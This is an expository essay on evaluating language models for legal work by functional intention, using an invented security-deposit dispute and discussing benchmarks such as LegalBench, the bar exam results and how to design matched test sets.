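# Evaluating language models as legal assistants by type of task

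## Legal work with language models and how it has been tested

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by continuing the text it receives. It can answer a question or comment on a contract when instructed to. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes courts that use these programs to sort incoming cases, lawyers who use them for research, contract review and drafting, and lay people who use them to understand a statute or a procedure. Mistakes can harm these users to different degrees, because a lawyer can look up a citation before relying on it, while a member of the public often lacks the training to notice that anything is wrong.

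The quality of the answers is hard to measure, partly because "legal work" covers very different requests. In an invented dispute, a tenant rents an apartment for two years and pays a deposit of $1,800. The landlord keeps all of it for repainting and a stained carpet, and sends the list of deductions 41 days after the tenant moves out. Their state, also invented, has a statute that lets landlords deduct for damage but not for ordinary wear, and gives them 30 days to send an itemized list. The statute contains no penalty for a late list. A clause in the lease requires the tenant to pay for repainting whatever the condition of the walls.

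This one quarrel can produce five types of task for a language model:

- Drafting: the tenant asks for a letter demanding the money back, ready to sign and send.
- Document review: the tenant's lawyer hands over the lease and the list of deductions and asks which terms and charges are open to challenge.
- Concept explanation: the tenant asks what "ordinary wear" means and whether faded paint counts.
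- Precedent search: the lawyer asks for court decisions on whether a landlord who sends the list late loses the right to deduct.
- Case-law mapping: the lawyer asks how courts have divided on that question, and which side the courts of this state are on.

### Precedents and authority

Precedent search and case-law mapping both depend on how courts use past decisions. A precedent is an earlier decision that a court treats as a guide, or as a rule, for a later case raising the same question. The part that carries over is the holding, which is the court's answer to a legal question it had to settle to decide the case. Suppose an appeals court once ruled that a landlord who sent the list two months late had to return the whole deposit, and remarked in passing that a delay of a day or two might be forgivable. The ruling on the late list is the holding, but the remark is not part of it, because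 the court did not need it to decide the case. Lawyers can also disagree about how widely a holding applies. The landlord in the invented dispute, who was eleven days late, would argue that the decision covers only long delays.

A precedent is binding authority when the court hearing the new case must follow it, normally because it came from a higher court in the same system. It is persuasive authority when the court may follow it but need not, as with a decision from a neighboring state. For the tenant, one decision by the state's own supreme court outweighs any number of decisions from neighboring states. An answer that accurately summarizes ten out-of-state decisions but misses that one could do the tenant's lawyer real harm.

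All this applies to common-law systems, such as those of England and most of the United States, where judges' decisions are a source of law alongside statutes. In civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany, a judge starts from an article of an enacted code. Earlier decisions show how courts have read the article, and a consistent line of decisions from a high court carries great weight in practice, but a single decision does not usually bind later judges. A French or German lawyer with the tenant's problem would begin with the code's rules on leases, then look for decisions and commentary on them. The correct response to a request to "find the authorities" therefore differs between Paris and New York, even when the facts are the same.

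### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model given only a question answers from what is loosely called memory, the billions of numbers (parameters) that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It has no copy of the statute to consult. The model tends to state rules correctly when thousands of training documents repeat them, but it may garble an obscure decision of a state appeals court or produce a realistic name and citation for a case that does not exist. It also has no information about decisions published after training ended.

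If the tenant's lawyer pastes the lease, the statute and the list of deductions into the prompt, the model can work from these documents and quote them in its answer. The likely faults also change. The model may overlook a clause, misread a date, or fill a gap in the file from memory without indicating it.

With a search tool, the model writes a query, other software runs it against a case-law database or the web, and the results come back as further input. The model can then read them and search again until it has enough. Of the three arrangements, only this one can find a decision from last month that nobody has supplied. The model can still miss the controlling case, and its answer will look just as complete when it does. A test score therefore means little unless the reader knows which arrangement the model used.

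### From the bar exam to LegalBench

Early tests mostly gave a program a short passage or just a question, along with a list of options. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) reviews several, including CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test of identifying the holdings of US decisions, and reports that specialized legal models had already saturated such tests. The test that drew public attention used a licensing exam. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use. The exam is worth 400 points: 200 for multiple-choice questions, 120 for six essays, and 80 for two practical tasks in which the candidate receives a file and writes a document from it.

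GPT-4 scored about 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, above the 270 that is enough to pass in the vast majority of states that use the exam. It answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with a student average of 68%, though students did better in torts (71% to 64.9%) and constitutional law. Its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6. OpenAI checked its training data for the questions and did not find them.

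OpenAI advertised GPT-4's bar exam score, the most famous early result, as around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure fits a percentile chart from a February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates have already failed in July. Against first-time takers, Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall, with a wide gap between multiple choice (79th) and the written half (42nd). Among candidates who passed, it was a little below the middle overall and at about the 15th percentile in writing. The written scores are also less reliable, because Martínez found several problems in how the researchers had graded them.

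Martínez also had doubts about the exam itself. It tests general law rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike the work of practicing lawyers. The comparison with people is also uneven, because human candidates sit the exam with their books closed, while a model can draw on a compressed version of its training text. Only the two practical tasks, worth a fifth of the points, look much like work on a client's file.

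Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) argued in *LegalBench* that bar exams do not always represent what people use models for, and that existing tests grouped every task involving law under "legal reasoning". They assembled 162 tasks from 36 sources, many written by legal professionals, and sorted the tasks into six kinds of reasoning. Four kinds follow a scheme that American law students learn as issue, rule, application, conclusion. In the deposit dispute, the issue is whether the landlord loses the right to deduct because the list was late. The rule comes from the statute and the decisions on it, applying it means comparing 41 days with the 30 allowed, and the conclusion is who keeps the money. The other two kinds are interpreting a text, such as a contract clause, and identifying the function of a passage of legal argument.

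Sorting tasks this way revealed differences that a total exam score would hide. GPT-4 averaged 89.9% when it had to state the outcome under a given rule and 59.2% when it had to recall the rule. Guha and colleagues also graded whether an explanation was correct separately from whether it contained analysis. If Alice sells Bob a bike, an explanation that the sales code governs because it governs goods is correct, but it contains analysis only if it adds that a bike is a good. A law-trained grader marked 58.5% of the explanations by GPT-3.5, the older model, as correct and only 44.2% as containing analysis. For GPT-4, the two figures were 82.2% and 79.7%.

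Of the 162 tasks, 155 have a fixed answer, which is yes or no, or a choice from a list. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that every question has an objectively correct answer, that none involves a long document, that most of the law is American, and that each step of reasoning is tested separately, so no task runs from a set of facts to a conclusion. Hu and colleagues add that the four-step scheme suits common-law reasoning better than code-based reasoning. If courts have split over late lists, the tenant's main legal question has no objectively correct answer and falls outside LegalBench.

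### Scores that no longer separate models

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, runs current systems on LegalBench and publishes the ranking. In its *LegalBench* table of October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Vals AI's results page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a margin of 0.42 points either side of that model's score, so the differences between the top three are too small to rank them reliably. The top 27 models are within 3.7 points of each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 1.3 points below the leader and costs about a seventh as much.

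Models that perform similarly on one type of legal task can differ greatly on another. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives models search tools and research questions written by practicing lawyers. A question counts as answered only if the response contains every element the lawyers required.

| Model | LegalBench, accuracy | Legal Research Bench, questions fully answered |
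|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.51% | 55.29% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% | 54.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.40% | 20.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.97% | 55.29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.86% | 18.27% |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84% | 49.04% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.74% | 15.87% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on LegalBench, the older test, and far behind it on the newer one. The newer test requires long runs of searching and reading with tools, so some of the spread in scores probably reflects skill with tools rather than knowledge of law. An answer also fails if it misses one element, so a slightly weaker model can score much lower. The newer test can't be used to pick the best model, because its top five models score within one point of each other and Vals AI gives a margin of about three and a half points for Claude Fable 5.1's score of 55.29%. It can still be used to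 distinguish strong models from middling ones, which is largely no longer possible with LegalBench.

Another problem with fixed-answer tests is that models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges and showed models only the options. Ovcharov removed every item that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reliably guess this way, but GPT-5.6 still picked the right option on 51.5% of the remaining 8,128, where chance is 25%. This is probably because wrong options often name a wrong deadline or authority, and a model that has absorbed enough law can spot the option that reads like a real rule. Doing so takes some legal knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can answer the question. The problem depends on the format of the options. On LEXam,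 a test built from law school exams, the options merely point to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"), and models without the question scored no better than chance.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) describes a cruder version of the problem in tests built from court registries. Researchers take a label, such as the type of court or the outcome, from the registry's records and ask a model to predict it from the decision. The decision sometimes states the label, and a high score then shows that the model can find it in the text.

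### Open-ended work and expert judgment

Hu and colleagues argue that evaluation should rest mainly on writing tasks, supported by multiple-choice and prediction tasks, because lawyers present their reasoning in prose. One automatic marking method measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. It works badly in law, where one word can change the result, as in "the landlord must return the deposit" and "the landlord may return the deposit." Another method uses a second language model to mark the answers. Hu and colleagues distrust this method because a model with weak legal reasoning may not recognize sound reasoning in another model's answer. They want legal experts involved, for instance in writing the marking criteria.

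Several benchmarks now include open-ended legal tasks, some alongside questions with fixed answers. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), from Taiwan, argues that most legal benchmarks rely too heavily on closed questions and adds 117 bar-exam essays to its 16,493 multiple-choice items. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has 1,042 questions, ranging from multiple choice to answers of up to 150 words to full case problems with expert reference answers. *LexRubric* (2026) has no fixed answers and instead uses 12,337 expert-written criteria to score responses to 649 Chinese consultation and exam tasks.

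Other projects evaluate complete pieces of legal work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, updated on November 19, 2026, runs a test by the legal software company Harvey. The model receives a folder of documents and must produce the finished work without internet access. The top-ranked model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.30% of the individual criteria but met every criterion on only 27.08% of the tasks. Two language models grade the work, so Hu and colleagues' doubt about automatic marking applies to these figures.

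Human experts judged the answers in at least one large comparison. *Invitation to cheat*, in Scottish Legal News, describes a Stanford study led by Julian Nyarko, a coauthor of LegalBench, in which law professors preferred AI answers to those of their colleagues. Sixteen professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons of answers to 40 contract law questions, without knowing who had written each answer (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*).

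A result like that applies to explaining contract law to students, and it may not carry over to another task, even for the same user. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on the civil legal problems of ordinary people. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports that the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services, and did better at explaining the law. The tenant could get a sound explanation of ordinary wear without learning which local office helps people recover a deposit.

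## Functional intention as the unit of evaluation

The functional intention of a request is what the user wants to do next with the answer. It is narrower than the user's goal. All five requests in the deposit dispute share the goal of getting the $1,800 back. But the tenant wants a letter to sign and send, while the lawyer wants court decisions to cite, and neither answer could replace the other. A task type is a class of requests that share a functional intention. Each type has its own response format, which is the form an answer must take to be usable.

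Sorting legal requests by area of law, type of document or reasoning skill produces different groups from sorting them by functional intention. Area of law puts all five requests together and separates the tenant's letter from a letter demanding unpaid wages, although the two letters do the same job. Requests about the same type of document can have different intentions, because a user may want to draft a lease, find the risky terms in one, or understand a single term. Requests with different intentions can also require the same reasoning skill. For example, both the tenant's letter and the review depend on comparing 41 days with the 30 allowed, which LegalBench calls applying a rule.

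The wording of a request is sometimes poor evidence of the user's intention. A client who has just received court papers, for example, may not know what the reply to them is called. In one task of *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese test of legal practice, the model receives a client's informal story and must work out whether the client needs a complaint or a statement of defense. It must then write that document, leaving out the emotional detail and correcting inconsistencies in the facts.

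### Five requests and five standards

The criteria below are only the main ones for each request in the deposit dispute, and each disqualifying error is one example among several.

| Task type | What the answer must do | Response format | Main criteria | A disqualifying error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Demand the deposit in the tenant's name | A finished letter, ready to sign | Correct facts and amount, a sound legal basis, a suitable tone | Demanding a penalty that the statute does not contain |
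| Document review | Show the lawyer which terms and charges to challenge | A table of issues tied to clauses and charges | Every serious issue, few false alarms, exact quotation | Passing the repainting clause as harmless |
| Concept explanation | Let the tenant judge whether faded paint is ordinary wear | A short explanation in plain words, with an example | Correct law, clear language, relevance to the tenant's walls | Telling the tenant that landlords may charge for ordinary wear |
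| Precedent search | Give the lawyer decisions to cite on late lists | A ranked list with court, date and holding | Relevance, binding authority first, accurate holdings | Citing a case that does not exist |
| Case-law mapping | Show how courts have divided and where this state's courts stand | Decisions grouped into lines of cases | All the main lines, each decision on the correct side | Presenting a split as settled law |

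A sentence can be right in one of these answers and wrong in another. "A landlord who sends the list late loses the right to deduct" is a fair position to take in the tenant's letter if some courts have accepted it. In a map of the case law, the same sentence leaves out the split that the lawyer asked about. The map needs a balanced account of both lines of cases, but including that account in the letter would give the landlord a defense.

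### Why one standard misjudges some answers

The argument for evaluating by functional intention is short:

1. An answer to a legal request is good if it serves the use the user has for it.
2. Uses differ in the form and content they need.
3. So a single standard for all answers will misjudge some of them.

*Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) draws on two bodies of theory that support the premises. Legal functionalism, which the paper traces to the American jurists Roscoe Pound and Karl Llewellyn, locates the value of law in its practical effects on society rather than in the coherence of its doctrines. Legal answers can also be valuable for their practical effects. Genre analysis studies how writers shape texts for particular situations. For example, a government advisory for the public puts plain language and procedure first, whereas a court judgment relies on technical terms.

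Zheng and colleagues give the example of a tenant whose heater has been broken for weeks and who asks whether it is all right to stop paying rent. Tasks in the style of older benchmarks would ask for legal labels such as "constructive eviction", an analysis of whether the landlord has breached a warranty, or the governing section of the California Civil Code. A lawyer could use any of these. The answer Zheng and colleagues want tells the tenant to send the landlord a written notice and pay the rent into an escrow account, where a third party holds it, instead of simply stopping.

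But serving the user's purpose can't be enough on its own. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts in which Reddit users described using language models in their own legal matters. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a formal letter citing relevant law. Several said that a lawyer-style letter, even an imperfect one, had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. Owens and colleagues conclude that the form of such a letter can have effects even when its claims are unsound.

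A letter citing an invented statute might therefore get the deposit back, but it would still be a bad letter, because it deceives the landlord and leaves the tenant exposed if anyone checks. So the first premise must require that the answer serve its use honestly and within the law. It also has to allow for users who misjudge what they need. If the tenant's time to sue runs out next week, a polite letter giving the landlord a month to reply does what the tenant asked, but the tenant may lose the right to sue while waiting.

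The second premise has better support. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on the exam for advocates who file cases in India's Supreme Court, but excluded the drafting paper from its scores. The court's rules specify details such as the title of the case, the signatures and the page numbering, and text-only models often got these wrong even when the legal content was plausible. A certified advocate marked one trial draft "not evaluable" because of its formal defects. One draft is weak evidence about models, but the court's rules apply to every filing.

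Content varies with use as well, even within drafting. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 papers on language models in law, including a project in which models wrote messages for mediators in disputes between landlords and tenants. Writing such messages requires recognizing and calming hostility, while contracts and judgments depend more on legal reasoning. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reports that Claude followed the formal requirements for consumer complaints well, while evaluators praised the human drafts for their strategic framing. Drafting is therefore a fairly broad category, and evaluators may need separate criteria for letters, contracts and court filings.

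The conclusion follows only if the common standard is specific. "Does the answer serve its purpose?" fits every request, but each assessor must decide what the purpose requires. "Does the answer support every statement with authority?" is specific, but citing authority for every statement, which suits a list of precedents, would clutter an explanation for the tenant.

*Thomson* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Legal experts wrote 2,009 queries of the kind they would put to a model in their daily work, and raters compared anonymous pairs of answers. They used the same criteria for every query, judging legal soundness, completeness and relevance, and also gave an overall preference. This is a reasonable design, because an expert judging answers to their own query knows what the answer is for and can take that into account without a taxonomy, but an assessor who receives someone else's query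 has to infer its purpose. An overall preference also doesn't show whether the losing answer got the law wrong or was merely in the wrong form.

Automatic measures produce the clearest misjudgments. Kelsall and colleagues found that 80.7% of the papers used quantitative metrics, and that the most common ones are better suited to classifying texts than to judging prose. In one study of a legal question-answering system, the model's precision was 35% when answers had to match the reference exactly, but 81.2% when the matching allowed small differences in wording.

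*Pub-LawBench* seems to contain another case. On one set of questions about statutes, Zheng and colleagues scored answers by their similarity to a reference text. Gemini 3 scored 29.4 and GPT-5.2 28.7, while Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model, scored 56.4. The two large models scored far higher than Qwen2.5-3B on most tasks with fixed answers, so the measure probably penalized the style of their answers rather than a lack of legal knowledge.

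Zheng and colleagues also add three measures meant for the public: coverage of the key points, legal reliability, and whether the text has the structure its format requires. But the benchmark still rewards lawyerly writing. They prompt the model to act as a legal assistant or senior lawyer and to write in a professional legal style. A fifth of the reliability score depends on professional terminology, including how densely the answer uses legal terms. An answer in plain language would lose those points, even though it would be more useful to the tenant with the broken heater.

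### Mixed, unclear and incomplete requests

Real requests often combine several intentions. In the Reddit accounts, 77.1% of users used a model for drafting, 40.5% for research and 32.0% for reviewing documents. These shares total well over 100% because people used models for several tasks in the same dispute. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) examined 2,122 English-language chatbot conversations, 1,367 of which had legal content. Explanation was the main request in 21.4% of the legal conversations, but 36.6% included it.

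An evaluator can usually split such a request and judge each part by its own standard. If the tenant asks what ordinary wear means and then asks for a letter, the explanation should be clear and the letter should be ready to send. This works less well when one part depends on another. A letter that repeats a wrong explanation fails even if it is well written, and separate scores would count the same mistake twice. Kelsall and colleagues recommend that researchers investigate these dependencies, since a system may have to get several related tasks right to be of any use.

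A more serious objection is that the assessor has to guess what the user meant. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analyzed 3,847 queries that 1,252 people sent to a Czech legal-aid service running GPT-4 in 2023. Only 28.57% of the queries set any requirement for the answer, such as a structure or a set of steps. Some were a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce".

The person who writes a test task can record the intention in the case file (the facts, documents and instructions that come with the task), so that the assessor doesn't have to guess what to look for. But if the model is also given the intention, the test no longer measures whether it can work out what a user wants, and the person who types "rent" depends on that skill. A thorough evaluation would always give the intention to the assessor and withhold it from the model in some tasks.

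It is also unclear how well people agree on intentions. Kuk and Harasta had GPT-4o label the queries and did not check its labels. Mohseni and Spanakis used GPT-5.6 Sol and had two reviewers check 200 conversations. The reviewers, who were computer scientists rather than lawyers, agreed 96.5% of the time on whether the user was seeking guidance, but they did not check the type of request.

Some qualities, such as accuracy, matter in every answer. This is compatible with the argument, which is only that some criteria differ between tasks, and a scoring sheet can include both shared and task-specific criteria. Even accuracy depends partly on how a statement is used. For example, the sentence about late lists was acceptable as the tenant's position but inaccurate as a description of the case law.

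Some requests are hard to classify. Suppose someone pastes in the repainting clause and asks, "Is this clause valid?" Mohseni and Spanakis file a similar question, "What does this clause mean?", under document review because it asks the model to analyze an existing document. Under functional intention, the category depends on what the user will do with the answer. A lawyer choosing which terms to attack needs a finding on whether the clause is valid, the rule it conflicts with, and an estimate of how strong a challenge would be. A tenant who doesn't understand how a signed lease might not be binding needs an explanation. If the case file doesn't show which the user needs, an assessor should accept either.

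Even when the subject of a request is clear, the right answer can depend on who is asking. A lawyer who asks "What happens if the landlord sends the list late?" needs authorities and their limits, while a tenant needs the rule in plain words, a warning if the courts disagree, and probably a next step. Kelsall and colleagues make the same point about language, noting that a text that is accurate and useful to a lawyer may be of poor quality for a layperson. The case file should therefore include the user's role, because a different role can change the task type even when the wording stays the same.

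Other requests lack a decisive fact. If the tenant asks whether the list came too late without giving the date of moving out, the best reply is to ask for that date. The tenant's intention is the same as before, but no direct answer can serve it yet, so a test that requires one will give the best reply a lower score.

*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of this situation, SG-LegalClarify. Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions on Singapore law and left out necessary information in 760 of them. For instance, someone caught speeding might ask about the penalty without mentioning the vehicle, the speed or the demerit points already on their license. Each incomplete question also has a complete version, which brings the total to 1,860 scenarios. The models could ask a simulated user questions before answering,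 and three AI judges graded their responses against criteria written by experts.

Without web search, the 19 models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. They also asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios, so training a model to ask more often would not by itself solve the problem. When facts were missing, the models asked about only 39% of the relevant ones on average. Even when models had web search and asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion only 55.6% of the time and a wrong one 32.1% of the time. An evaluation needs to score both whether a model asks for the right facts and whether it applies the law to them correctly, because these are separate skills.

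### How researchers have divided legal requests

Lists of legal tasks differ mainly because their makers had different starting points. *LegalMidm* (2026), a project to train a Korean legal model, started with a market survey. Its researchers searched for "legal AI" in several countries and looked at the services of the top ten companies in each. Most of the services answered questions, answered questions about a document, summarized documents or drafted them. After consulting two attorneys, the researchers chose complaints and petitions as the documents to draft. They also added multiple-choice questions, although clients don't ask for these. A market survey shows what companies sell, which may not be what users need.

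For *UCL-Bench*, Gan, Feng and colleagues (2025) interviewed eleven legal experts, including judges, prosecutors, attorneys and law professors, and collected 28 possible uses of language models in five settings: the general public, colleges, law offices, courts and prosecutors' offices. They added five more from an online questionnaire, then dropped any use that fewer than 10% of respondents chose. This left 22 tasks, each with 50 examples. Every example pairs "information", the user's situation, with "needs", what the user wants from the model. The "needs" part is close to a functional intention. Experts also wrote guidance for each example on what an answer must mention and what it should ideally mention.

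Gan and colleagues then sorted the tasks by Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that ranks mental operations from remembering up to creating. The levels were a poor guide to performance. GPT-4 compared each model's conversations with those of ChatGPT, and the model Qwen 14B won 47.3% of the comparisons overall. Within the "create" level, it won 92.5% on prosecutors' documents, 38.2% on lawyers' documents and 15.0% on legal essays. The gap between prosecutors' and lawyers' documents is also a reason not to treat all drafting as one task. Results varied less across tasks for a later model, Qwen-2.5 7B, which won between about 68% and 86% of comparisons on every task.

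*LegalRewardBench* (2026) also borrows from Bloom's taxonomy, with five levels that run from recalling statutes to writing documents. These levels can help a developer see which ability a model lacks. They are less useful to a lawyer who wants a system for reviewing leases, because a single review involves recalling the law, understanding the lease and judging which problems matter.

*A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) comes closer to a separate standard for each use, because it gives each family of tasks its own evaluation question. For finding cases, the question is whether the authorities are relevant, controlling and explainable. But the survey groups drafting and review together, and the question for both is whether the text is coherent and safe to pass on for review. A list of problems in a lease could pass that test and still leave out the repainting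 clause.

In the 140 papers that Kelsall and colleagues reviewed, the most common use was legal analysis (44%), followed by answering questions (31%), predicting judgments (17%) and drafting. They mainly criticize researchers for reducing these uses to tasks that are easier to score. Nearly all the prediction studies had models choose from a list of outcomes, often just guilty or not guilty, and much of the document analysis consisted of labeling clauses.

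None of these taxonomies uses exactly these five task types: drafting, document review, concept explanation, precedent search and case-law mapping. Mohseni and Spanakis's taxonomy comes closest, with categories for drafting, review and explanation. It has none for precedent search or case-law mapping, probably because members of the public rarely ask for either. Drafting was the main request in 10.0% of the conversations with legal content, and document review in 1.4%.

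The share for drafting is far below the 77.1% in the Reddit accounts, but the two samples are very different. People who post about their dispute have usually done something about it, often by sending a letter. Mohseni and Spanakis oversampled legal conversations and warn against reading their figures as the share of legal requests among chatbot users generally. The Czech figures can't settle the matter, because the legal-aid service told users it could not draft documents.

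Advice on the user's own rights and options, as in "Can my landlord evict me for this?", is not among the five types, yet it was the main subject of 52.1% of the legal conversations. In another 13.2%, users asked how to carry out a procedure, such as filing an appeal. In 35.07% of the Czech queries, users sought advice on what to do. An explanation of ordinary wear helps the tenant understand the dispute, but advice must also account for the rest of the situation, including the evidence, the cost of suing and the time left to sue. The five types therefore fit the work of lawyers better than the needs of the public.

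## Fixed task sets and matched case materials

Evaluators must first decide whose requests the evaluation represents. Suppose a legal-aid office wants to know which of several models would help most with its housing cases. The population is then all the legal work those cases produce, and the test tasks are a sample of it. If the office chooses the tasks before running any model and gives every model the same ones, no model can score higher because it got easier cases.

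### Choosing and sampling the work

The office could sample from its own closed cases. Law firms have a more detailed record in their time entries, the short notes lawyers write to bill clients for their work. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) describes a test for which the company's lawyers turned the work recorded in such entries into prompts, attaching documents where a task needed them.

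| Transactional tasks | Share | Litigation tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate strategy and advising | 28.3% | Analysis of litigation filings | 25.5% |
| Drafting | 24.5% | Case management | 23.4% |
| Legal research | 13.2% | Drafting | 14.9% |
| Due diligence | 11.3% | Case law research | 8.5% |
| Risk assessment and compliance | 9.4% | Transcript analysis | 8.5% |
| Negotiation strategy | 5.7% | Document review and analysis | 6.4% |
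| Deal management | 3.8% | Regulatory and advising | 6.4% |
| Transaction structuring | 3.8% | Trial preparation and oral argument | 6.4% |

These percentages fit a set of 53 transactional and 47 litigation tasks, of which only four would be case law research. That number may reflect its place in a large firm's work, but four tasks are too few to show which model is better at it. The problem is worse with smaller samples, such as the 30 BigLaw Bench tasks (16 transactional and 14 litigation) used in *JudgmentBench* (2026). An evaluator who wants to compare models within each task type should therefore sample equal numbers of each type. The evaluator can still calculate an overall score by weighting the results by each type's share of real work.

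Filtering the sample also changes what the scores represent. Harvey concentrated on work that models of 2024 could do or should have been able to do, and left out much that lawyers do for clients. In *Fact construction as a missing layer in legal AI*, Shao, Yu and Huang (2026) studied legal consultations using 100 records from a university legal clinic in Taiwan, selecting only records with enough facts to allow a comparison. This suited their purpose, but a legal-aid office that did the same would exclude its vaguest cases, which may be the hardest.

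Some test sets combine real queries with questions written for the test. *LexRubric* includes consultation queries from parties to disputes, companies and public bodies, and questions that experts wrote with a judicial-exam platform. The exam-style questions contain denser legal knowledge. A model could do well on them and badly on the real queries, so an evaluator should report the two scores separately.

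### Writing the request and assembling the case file

The evaluator next writes each request, preferably in a real user's words, and decides whether to state the expected format. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* prescribed the format completely. For open questions, the prompt asked for four labeled fields: the applicable rules, an analysis of five to eight sentences, the case law and a conclusion. For short-answer questions, it asked for three to five sentences, a list of key terms and the legal source. Software could then separate the parts of every answer and score them in the same way.

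A prescribed format keeps a model from losing points for guessing the wrong layout. But it also reveals part of what the user wants, and a lawyer who needs a finished letter has no use for four labeled fields. Format instructions can also affect the content. When Harvey told general-purpose models to cite a source after each statement about a document, they often invented quotations or page numbers, and the quality of their answers fell. Those were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. For most tasks, it is sensible to specify a format only when a real user would.

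The case file should contain everything a competent lawyer would need for the task, but nothing that reveals the answer. Shao and colleagues removed the field containing the proposed legal advice from each clinic record. The Colombian researchers found after running their test that some questions were about a particular government resolution that the prompt did not include. At most one of the 15 models answered each of these correctly. A lawyer from outside the project can catch such gaps by attempting every task with only the file.

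Evaluators who use real cases also have to protect the people in them. Shao and colleagues replaced names with labels such as "Party A", and models then sometimes lost track of who had done what. Invented names would probably cause less confusion.

Experts then write the reference standard, such as a list of issues for a document review or a set of decisions for a precedent search. They should do this before they see any model's answer, so that a persuasive answer can't influence the standard. It helps if two experts work independently, because their disagreements show where the law or the task is unclear. In the Colombian project, reviewers edited 93% of the questions before approving them, but in most areas of law a single specialist did the expert review. After the review, one answer option still gave a figure as "thirty percent (10%)".

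### The date of the law, search and training data

A correct answer can become wrong when the law changes. Until the end of 2025, Czech law distinguished several forms of care for children after a divorce, such as care by one parent and alternating care. Since January 1, 2026, judges have instead specified how the parents divide the time. Every task should therefore state which date's law applies, and the experts should write the reference standard for that date. The Colombian multiple-choice prompt asked for the law in force but gave no date. Only one of the 15 models correctly answered a question that depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, and the researchers attributed this to the models' training having ended too early. A task meant to test reasoning rather than up-to-date knowledge should include the ruling in the case file.

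Whether models should be allowed to search depends on the type of task. Drafting, review and explanation can work from a complete file, but precedent search and case-law mapping make little sense without a database. The Colombian researchers banned search to measure what the models had learned in training. An evaluator who allows search should also give every system the same frozen copy of the database. If the systems search the live web, the best option is to run them all within a few days and save the pages they open.

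Contamination occurs when test tasks or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Harvey built its tasks on public documents so that others could inspect the evaluation, but models may have been trained on those documents. The Colombian researchers collected new questions, many of them in workshops between November 2025 and March 2026. Models trained before the questions were written can't have memorized the answers, but that protection ends once a later model trains on them. Evaluators usually guard against contamination by publishing a few sample tasks and keeping the rest private. If a file comes from a reported case, they can also change the names, dates and amounts, provided a lawyer checks that the changes don't alter the legal result.

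### Freezing and running

Before the run, the evaluator fixes the requests, files, reference standards, model versions, settings and number of answers to collect per task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering a model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the behavior under test and can bias the result. Averaging the scores of several answers to each task is safer, although it can't make up for having too few tasks.

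The frozen plan also needs a rule for unusable answers. In a Czech experiment on child custody, discussed below, 386 of 2,880 answers did not give the requested figure, and the researchers left them out, although for a client such an answer would be a failure. If the evaluator finds an error in a task after the run, they should remove the task for every system and publish the results with and without it.

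### The same file for every system

Matching can mean giving all systems the same file, using one file for all five task types, or comparing two files that differ in a single feature. Giving all systems the same file makes the comparison between them more precise by an amount that is easy to calculate.

Suppose two systems' scores on a 100-point scale each have a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks. With 40 tasks, each system's average has a standard error of 15/√40, or 2.37 points, which is the typical error from having drawn these 40 tasks rather than others. If the two systems had different tasks, their errors would be independent, and the difference between their averages would have a standard error of √(2.37² + 2.37²), or 3.4 points.

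When the systems share their tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both averages, and much of this effect disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. Miller gives the formula:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the two systems' scores across the tasks. It is 0 if one system's score on a task does not help predict the other's, and 1 if the two scores rise and fall in exact proportion. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is √(5.625 + 5.625 − 6.75) = √4.5, or about 2.1 points. Without matching, each system would need 100 tasks to reach the same precision.

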